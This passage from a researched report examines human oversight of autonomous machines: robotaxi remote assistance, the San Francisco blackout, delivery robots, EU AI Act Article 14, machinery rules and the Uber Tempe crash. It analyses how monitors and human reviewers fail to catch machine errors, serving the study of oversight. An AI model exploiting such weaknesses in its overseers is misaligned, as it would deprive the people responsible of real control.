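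A plant could get better evidence at little cost by continuing to have operators review a random sample of the AI's actions after it has carried them out. Operators would mark the actions they would have refused, without seeing the results, and engineers would check whether those actions turned out worse than the rest. If they did, the plant would know that its operators could still catch bad actions, and which kinds of action should require approval again.

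## Records from fleets with remote human helpers

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks use remote assistance, which reverses human-in-the-loop review. A driverless car makes nearly all its decisions alone, and its software determines which ones a person sees, whereas the refinery program showed its operator every proposed change to a valve setting.

In early 2026, seven of these companies described their arrangements to Edward Markey, a US senator. Aurora's specialists respond only when a driverless truck requests help (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's agents answer a question and return to a pool, and don't watch the cars for signs of trouble. Tesla's software assigns operators to requests, so they can't connect to a car whenever they like. If a car's software makes a wrong decision with high confidence, it doesn't request help, and nobody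 at the remote centre has a chance to object. KnowNo's kitchen robot had the same weakness, and some of Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in 2025 without requesting help.

The earlier formula for a reviewer's benefit needs another term to cover this:

dangerous decisions stopped = N × p × q × c

As before, *N* is the number of decisions and *p* is the share that is dangerous. The car asks about a share *q* of the dangerous decisions, and the agent catches a share *c* of those. Suppose a fleet makes 10 dangerous decisions a year and asks about 3 of them. Agents who catch 90 percent would stop 2.7, and perfect agents would stop 3. If the cars asked about 6, the 90 percent agents would stop 5.4. In this example, the company would gain far more from cars that are better at recognising when to ask than from better agents.

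Some requests still work like human-in-the-loop review. When Motional's car meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops and sends an agent a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. With other requests, the car keeps working out the answer itself after asking for help. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers.

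### Senator Markey's inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote agents intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Markey had also asked how often an agent's input changed what the vehicle did, which would have shown more about the agents' value than the frequency of interventions alone.

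The companies gave several reasons. May Mobility argued in its letter that the numbers could mislead because the rate changes as the technology improves and companies count sessions differently. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, and said that requests per mile had fallen. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrets, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora offered a private briefing.

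May Mobility has a point, because a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one. But a company could still publish its rate of requests, define what counts as one, and report how often agents rejected the car's plan. Motional came closest to explaining what its agents do. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6 percent. This suggests the cars learned to handle such obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, readers can't tell whether agents had less work.

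The companies were more open about network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent.

| Company | Typical one-way delay, in milliseconds |
| --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |

May Mobility reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox reported 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Senator Ed Markey's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no such research, and no federal standard, for remote assistance.

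Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to start helping, but the companies that gave figures mostly reported the network delay. That delay matters a great deal when someone is steering the car remotely, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels a little over 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. It matters much less when an agent is telling a stationary car whether a road is closed, because the request may have to wait for a free agent, who may then take several seconds to understand the picture.

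### Why companies limit what helpers can do

Six of the companies said their agents don't drive the vehicles. Aurora's design has no remote controls for steering, braking or acceleration, so an outsider who broke into the system could not use such controls to drive the truck. Tesla lets operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, so they can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

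About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo says it needs agents in several locations to provide help around the clock as it expands. Markey objects that the agents in the Philippines may not know American traffic rules. The concern is reasonable, but the agent who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus in January 2026 was in Michigan.

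All seven companies also said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. In Waymo's example, a car waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was approaching. The car's own sensors act as an interlock here because they can detect the cyclist whatever the remote agent recommends.

That protection is much weaker when the agent misinterprets a situation. If a car requests help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Markey's office rightly cites the school-bus case as evidence against the companies' assurance, though the case doesn't show that a car would follow an agent's advice if doing so meant hitting a cyclist.

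The letters describe precautions against tired or careless agents, but not how often agents are wrong. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla audits a random selection of requests. Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme against industry best practice. Such an audit can check whether training and procedures exist and are followed, but operators can still miss alarms in a plant with good procedures.

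### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives its staffing as of 17 February: about 70 agents on duty at a time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

agents busy on average = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

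If each Waymo car sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the requests would keep an average of 25 agents busy. Both figures are assumptions, because Waymo publishes neither. At the fleet's weekly mileage, one request an hour would be about one every 8 miles.

Seventy agents would then seem more than enough. If the cars requested help independently of one another, the fleet would need more than 40 agents at once less than 1 percent of the time. In practice the margin would be smaller, because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified to handle it, and some of the 70 are on a team for collisions and other complex events.

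But the cars' requests for help are not independent when a storm floods a district or a power cut turns off its traffic lights. Suppose a power cut affects 800 of the 3,000 cars. Each drives for two minutes, reaches a dark signal and requests permission to cross. The other 2,200 cars still send one request each per hour.

| Situation | Requests per minute, if nobody waits | Agents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
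| Ordinary hour | 50 | 25 |
| Power cut, cars ask at every dark signal | 357 | 178 |
| Power cut, cars ask at one dark signal in ten | 76 | 38 |

If 70 agents were on duty and 18 were busy with the rest of the fleet, 52 would be left to help the cars affected by the power cut. Each of those cars would drive for two minutes and then wait nearly six minutes for an agent. Agents' mistakes don't cause this wait, and faster network connections would barely shorten it.

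### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote human agent a request to confirm that they can proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, what happened next.

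Some traffic signals were out by noon, and the cars handled this for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose well above their usual level and responses slowed. Some cars sat stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars continued on their own after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings didn't involve a long stop, even if every long stop was at a dark signal.

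San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". The figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car can stop several times. More seriously, it reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's emergency hotline was also slow to answer. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote agents to cars, although it had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

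Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but when many cars wait at the same junctions, they obstruct everyone else, so the fleet has no safe way to wait. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so agents may have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car's request separately.

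The same power cut can also affect the agents' connection to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Several companies design their cars to pull over or stop if they lose contact, but a car in a blocked lane may have no room to pull over.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports this, since the signals had been failing for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend service. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

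The second remedy removes some human checks. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution in its early deployment and is adapting them to its larger fleet. The change may well be right, because the table shows that having cars ask less often can achieve much more than hiring a few more agents. But it would be easier to judge if Waymo published how often agents had told cars not to cross. If agents almost always let the cars cross, the checks caused delay for little benefit. If they refused one crossing in a hundred, 7,000 crossings could include as many as 70 that the cars would have got wrong.

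### Crash rates measure the cars and their helpers together

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one in the driver's seat.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
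| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo had about 3. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the data for others to check. Its researchers have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The human figures account for where Waymo's cars drive but not the time of day, and they cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. These limits probably can't explain a difference as large as 95 percent, so the comparison is strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than human drivers, even when no person approves each action.

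All these miles come from a system in which cars could ask for help, so the published crash rates don't show whether the remote agents are unnecessary or are responsible for the low number of crashes. The rates would be the same whether the agents had prevented, for example, 10 serious crashes or none. Without the agents, the cars would have had 13 serious crashes in the first case, still 78 percent fewer than human drivers, and the same 3 in the second.

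Waymo says remote assistance helps it expand safely but isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Remote agents may therefore do more to prevent blocked roads and stranded passengers than to prevent crashes. Crash rates count collisions with a stopped Waymo, but they leave out much of this benefit and some of the harm when assistance fails, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

A company could separate the remote agent's contribution from the car's by having each car record what it would do if no answer came. Engineers could then simulate that action and compare it with the one the agent chose. May Mobility already turns sessions that agents could have handled better into simulations for training.

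Records from smaller fleets provide even less evidence. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rates in the table, drivers would average about 1.4 crashes with any injury over that distance and would have about a one in four chance of having none. They would average fewer than one serious-injury crash in 3.8 million miles.

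### Delivery robots on pavements

Operators of delivery robots have published some of the intervention data that the car companies withheld. Woowa Brothers announced that its Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's figure, which does not come from an independent study, and *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) repeats it from Lee.

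Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery service Baemin, started with four robots around a shop in Seoul in February 2025 and now has more than 20, which drive over 7,000 kilometres a month. Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at first.

The 99.2 percent is a share of distance, although it appears in Lee's headline as a share of journeys. On a 2-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8 percent is 16 metres, about the width of a large road. If each intervention covered 16 metres on average, a robot would need an average of one per trip. A robot could therefore drive 99.2 percent of the distance alone and still need help on most deliveries.

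Woowa Brothers also stopped having operators watch every robot continuously. The system now gives them a task only when it requests an intervention. This change from monitoring with power to intervene to remote assistance could reduce interventions even if the robots made as many mistakes as before, because an operator who would once have seen a robot drift towards a pedestrian and stopped it may no longer be watching.

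The operators' workload may have changed less than it appears from the figures. Each operator oversees roughly eight times as many robots, but each delivery needs about an eighth as many interventions. If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, an operator still intervenes about as often. Robots wait longer, though, when many stop at once. If snow stops 20 of an operator's robots and each needs a minute of help, the last one waits about 20 minutes. It used to wait two or three, because each operator had fewer robots to help.

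Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the US, announced in December 2026 that new navigation software had cut supervisors' interventions by a third. According to Rojas, the software also raised the robots' speed by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. The robots may have become better at moving through crowds, or they may now continue in risky situations where they used to stop and request help. Collisions per kilometre before and after the change would help distinguish these explanations, but neither Rojas's account of Serve nor Lee's account of Baemin includes collision rates.

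Intervention counts can miss failures in which no remote helper was involved. In an earlier collision, a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that the system meant to make it yield to pedestrians had put it in the man's way.

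## What laws and safety guidance require of human oversight

Companies design machines around laws and official guidance, which show what authorities think a person can do but seldom include measurements of how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Some of these rules are binding, while others are advice that a plant can ignore.

### Advice on AI in industrial plants

On 3 December 2025, agencies from the US, Australia and five allied countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the writing, and BP, Cisco and other companies contributed.

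The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. Slow response is a poor reason for human review, because waiting for approval adds to the delay. It's a better reason to keep conventional controllers where equipment needs a fast response. NSA (2025), which co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice more narrowly, as putting a human in the loop for critical decisions.

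If the AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest reviewing them under the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge more caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. When AI updates the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger these interventions.

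On the distillation column, for example, the program might adjust the steam valve freely between 38 and 42 percent, but need approval to go outside that range or whenever a second thermometer disagreed with the first. Unlike KnowNo's confidence threshold, the thermometer check can alert the operator to a mistake even when the program is confident.

The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They worry that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. Language models have improved since December 2025, but a plant would still need evidence that one was reliable enough for a safety function.

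Even when a language model is kept out of safety decisions, its errors can mislead the people making those decisions. An operator who asks it why the column is overheating may act on a false answer. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own observations. They also want staff to know how many false alarms an AI raises for each real event it detects, the same comparison that made Petrov's missile warning doubtful.

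The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access back in. If the AI can't send a command to the steam valve, a person has to carry out its advice, however busy the shift is. This doesn't ensure that the person checks the advice first.

For AI that does control equipment, the agencies recommend a fallback to ordinary automation or manual control, with performance and safety limits that trigger the switch. Google's cooling system falls back automatically, but the Yokkaichi column would depend on its operators. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose manual skills.

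The guidance lists better safety and reliability among the benefits of human-in-the-loop decisions, but it doesn't specify what share of errors an operator would need to catch. British guidance on alarms is more demanding because it requires companies to provide more evidence when they claim a larger benefit from a plant's operators.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some that control critical infrastructure or keep products safe. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that a system must enable those people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the steam valve, although the law may not class that program as high-risk.

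| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the steam valve |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | The operator knows which kinds of feed the program misjudges |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The operator knows that months of good advice make bad advice easier to accept |
| Interpret the output correctly | The operator knows whether a confidence score covers a faulty thermometer |
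| Ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | The operator can leave the valve at 40 percent |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button hands the valve back to a conventional controller |

The duty to make a system understandable would have mattered on the 737 MAX, where Boeing left the MCAS software out of the pilots' manuals. Pilots can't watch for failures in software they don't know about. But an operator can understand how a system works in general and still not know whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

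Knowing about automation bias helps somewhat, but students in Skitka's study who had been warned about it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Experience doesn't eliminate the bias either. In a 2023 study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and even the experienced ones were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

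The awareness duty is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the supplier's manual covers automation bias, but not whether a tired operator remembers it on a night shift. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a refinery decides how many recommendations each operator reviews and what other work they have, and the program's supplier may never learn about these decisions.

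Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require human-in-the-loop review, in which a person approves a system's actions before it takes them. A program that moves a valve without approval can satisfy the article's override provision if the operator can move the valve back. Monitoring with the power to intervene may be enough, depending on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

Article 14 requires approval before action in one case, which is unrelated to valves or robots. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from camera images, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

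The word "separately" matters because two people catch more errors when they judge independently. If each would miss 10 wrong matches in 100 when working alone, fully independent reviewers would both miss only 1 in 100. With high dependence under the THERP formula, both would miss 5.5 in 100. Their judgments could be dependent because the second person knows what the first decided, or because both see only the photograph that misled the software.

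The required stop must bring the machine to a halt "in a safe state", which matters for machines that are dangerous when halted. A safe halt may be difficult to achieve for a humanoid robot in mid-stride or a robotaxi at a crowded junction.

Under Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that remain after a supplier has met the Act's other requirements. Process engineers take the same approach when they treat an operator as one of several protection layers. A supplier that relied on the operator to make up for an inaccurate program would be substituting oversight for the Act's other requirements.

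### Postponed dates and a different route for machinery

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amendment, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery.

| High-risk AI | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
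| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts | Yes, though the Commission may limit it where product law gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery, including factory robots | No | Machinery law must contain corresponding requirements by 2 August 2028 |

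A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a supplier that sold its first unit in November 2027 could keep selling the same electricity-supply system for years without meeting Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

This spares companies from redesigning equipment that works. But a supplier that significantly improves an old system must then meet all the new requirements, so some suppliers may put off improvements, including ones that would help the operator.

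The amendment also clarifies that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it only optimises performance. The two can be hard to tell apart. The steam-valve program, for example, is meant to increase the yield of saleable product, but a wrong setting could overheat the column. Its supplier might argue that the independent pressure switch would prevent any danger, but that would be true only if the switch worked.

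The Commission must update the EU's Machinery Regulation with requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, it will do this through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or member governments can block. Until those acts exist, nobody knows how closely the oversight duties for a factory robot will match Article 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, likewise says the effect will depend on the acts' precise content.

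### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a supervisor

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it will govern autonomous machines for up to a year and a half before the new AI requirements apply. Its safety requirements, published on EUR-Lex, place fewer demands on people than Article 14 does. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and work paced by the machine. They must also make sure foreseeable human errors don't lead to danger. Emergency stops may back up other safeguards but can't replace them.

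These requirements agree well with the experiments on people who monitor steady machines, since a designer who follows the requirements wouldn't make a machine's safety depend on such monitoring.

Some machines change their own behaviour as they learn. The regulation doesn't require a person to approve each change, but it sets four conditions.

- The machine can't act outside its defined task and space.
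- It can't change its own settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while learning.
- People can correct it at any time to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function records data on its safety-related decisions, and the data remain available for a year.

Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in terms they can understand. This gives them a chance to object, but a robot that mistakes a metal bowl for a plastic one will report that it is about to heat a plastic bowl, and the operator may not notice the error.

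Under the regulation, a "supervisor" of autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, is a person who watches them remotely but not continuously. The machines must perform their essential safety functions without the supervisor. Depending on the risks, they must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles, or both.

The supervisor can remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These orders work only if the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and if the protective devices are operating. The machine's safety functions stay on whatever the supervisor orders. If the supervisor restarts the machine without noticing a worker behind a shelf, the machine still has to detect the worker. As with Waymo's cars, this safeguard works only if the machine's sensors can detect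 the danger.

Read literally, the visibility rule could also prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine remotely when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor might most want to. Another provision reduces this danger by forbidding the machine to operate while the supervisory system is inactive. Designers would be wise to treat the system as inactive when the picture is lost, so that the machine stops by itself.

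The Machinery Regulation doesn't specify how many machines one supervisor may watch. It requires the machine to send an alert about unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention, so the machine's software determines much of what the supervisor notices. This reliance on alerts may become harder to reconcile with the AI Act's approach when the Commission adds the new requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to have people monitor a system for unexpected behaviour, while the Machinery Regulation is meant to spare them long periods of concentration. An alert can satisfy both in theory, but only if the machine recognises that something is wrong.

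### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes the new edition, which took nearly eight years to prepare. The new edition spells out safety function requirements that the 2011 edition only implied, sorts robots into classes that each have their own tests, and adds cybersecurity.

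A safety function is something the equipment does to reduce risk. ANSI, the American standards body, gives the example of devices that stop a robot when a person enters its enclosed area.

According to IDEC, a safety equipment maker, the new Part 1 also has a clause on local control, remote control and a "single point of control". Single control usually means that only one source can command the robot at a time. Without it, a technician could be working beside an arm when a colleague in another building approves its next movement without checking whether anyone is there.

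The standard leaves out many of the robots people are likely to worry about. ISO (2025) excludes household and medical robots, and service robots in places open to the public, from Part 2. It also doesn't cover the dangers of molten metal, explosive surroundings, or a robot's movement on a mobile platform. A company could therefore meet the standard for a robot arm in a foundry and still have to work out how the robot should abort pouring a ladle of molten metal.

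### Vehicles with no controls for a person

American regulators have gone further and approved vehicles that nobody inside can drive. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in robotaxis without steering wheels, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 of the vehicles over two years, but the company still needed state and local permission. In June, NHTSA had also proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, which was still pending at the end of July.

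Removing the steering wheel from a robotaxi changes little about ordinary driving, since Waymo's low crash rates already come from cars with no one in the driver's seat. A passenger who is reading or asleep is also a poor safeguard.

Manual controls matter more once a car has stopped. During the San Francisco blackout, people had to retrieve some of the stopped Waymo cars. If a robotaxi with no steering wheel blocks a fire station entrance, a firefighter can't drive it away, so the company needs another quick way to move it. A passenger may also want to stop a car that is heading into floodwater. A stop button would be enough for that, but the car would then have to choose a safe place to stop.

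NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the agency is removing barriers and enforcing its rules while it creates performance requirements. So NHTSA has approved the vehicles before finishing the requirements for how well they must drive. The limit on the number of vehicles reduces the harm if approving them early turns out to be a mistake.

A fleet of that size could also produce useful evidence. If 2,500 cars each drove as far as a Waymo does, they would cover about 350 million miles in two years. Human drivers would have about 73 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, at the rate used in Waymo's comparison. Zoox won't have its whole fleet at first, but even over a tenth of the mileage, human drivers would have about 7 such crashes, which is enough to detect whether Zoox's record is much worse.

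This approach judges a vehicle by its results, whereas Article 14 requires the people who oversee a system to have certain abilities. Results are the better evidence of safety when there are enough of them. A power station's operator can't gather experience comparable to 350 million miles of driving before letting AI control a turbine, so the regulator has to rely more on the design and on the people who oversee it.

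### Presence is easier to check than performance

An inspector can see whether a control room has an operator and a stop button, but will find it much harder to tell whether the operator would refuse a bad recommendation. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights raised this problem in a report on 14 September 2026, concluding that "the mere presence of a ‘human in the loop’ is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

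The committee's recommendations concern automated decisions about people, and they aren't law. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output. In a refinery, this would support having operators choose a steam setting before seeing the program's choice, at least for important decisions.

Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests of human involvement. Controllability and authority concern whether the reviewer has the practical power and the permission to act in the time available. Contestability means that the person affected by a decision should be able to challenge it. Such a challenge is more useful after a refused benefit claim than after a burst pipe, because an appeal can't undo physical damage. A plant could offer a similar safeguard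 by letting the crew working downstream of the column block changes to the valve before they are made.

Crick also cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often expect people to do things evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and can give false reassurance about flawed systems. For example, the presence of a weak reviewer may lead a regulator to accept a machine it would otherwise have rejected.

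The EDPS offers a stricter standard than the mere presence of a human, calling oversight effective only if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It says that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume that the system is making the decisions. In the earlier worked example, an engineer who took this literally would assume that the reviewer catches nothing, and would count all 10 of the machine's dangerous proposals each year until tests showed otherwise.

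### How large a test would have to be

Neither Article 14 nor the December 2025 guidance sets a minimum catch rate. A regulator that wanted one could require simulated shifts with planted errors. Suppose it wanted 95 percent confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90 percent of them. If the reviewer catches every one, the number needed is the smallest *n* for which:

0.9^*n* < 0.05

Catching 29 bad proposals in a row is strong evidence that a reviewer catches more than 90 percent of them, because a reviewer who catches exactly 90 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of doing so. A reviewer who misses one or two needs a longer test. The last column shows how long a realistic test would take if the machine makes 10,000 proposals a year and 1 in 1,000 is bad.

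| Bad proposals missed | Bad proposals needed to pass | Length of a test at the real error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 46 | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 61 | 6.1 years |

A plant could shorten the test to about ten days' worth of proposals by making 1 in 10 of them bad. But people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the result would probably overstate the share the reviewer normally catches. Ten plants with the same program could instead combine their results and finish a realistic test in about three and a half months. That would measure their reviewers as a group, so it could miss a reviewer who doesn't read the proposals.

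The test also has to count the good recommendations that operators refuse, because someone who refused everything would otherwise pass easily. It should include errors from a sensor that both the operator and the program rely on, and operators should do their other usual work during it. As with other drills, the regulator would learn more from a failure than from a pass.

The Machinery Regulation requires a record of decisions by safety software to be kept for one year, and an authority can ask for it to check that a machine complies. The record wouldn't show whether a person read a warning or why they accepted a proposal. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how suppliers should monitor high-risk AI after selling it, along with a voluntary template. The Commission could use the template to ask how many planted errors reviewers caught and how many good actions they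 refused.

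## Who is held responsible when a reviewer fails or is removed

Rules on human oversight mostly apply before anyone is hurt. After an accident, prosecutors, courts and insurers must decide who is responsible, and the person who was supposed to be watching the machine is easy to identify. The first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged only the person assigned to monitor it.

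### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor it and take over if it made a mistake. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

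| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classes it as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
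| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The design relied on the driver to take over during that second, but didn't alert her when the delay began.

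Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

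The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of precautions against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber's rival Cruise used two.

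### How the cases ended

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, a prosecutor from a neighbouring county decided whether to charge the company. In a letter to the local office, Polk (2019) found no basis for criminal liability for Uber and gave no reasons. Polk also asked for an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would have seen.

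Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

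They also said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, part of the distraction came from her job. But she had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, and its log recorded no such use. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms within two weeks of the crash (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). The settlement resolved the family's claim without a court examining the company's conduct.

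### Blame and the nearest person

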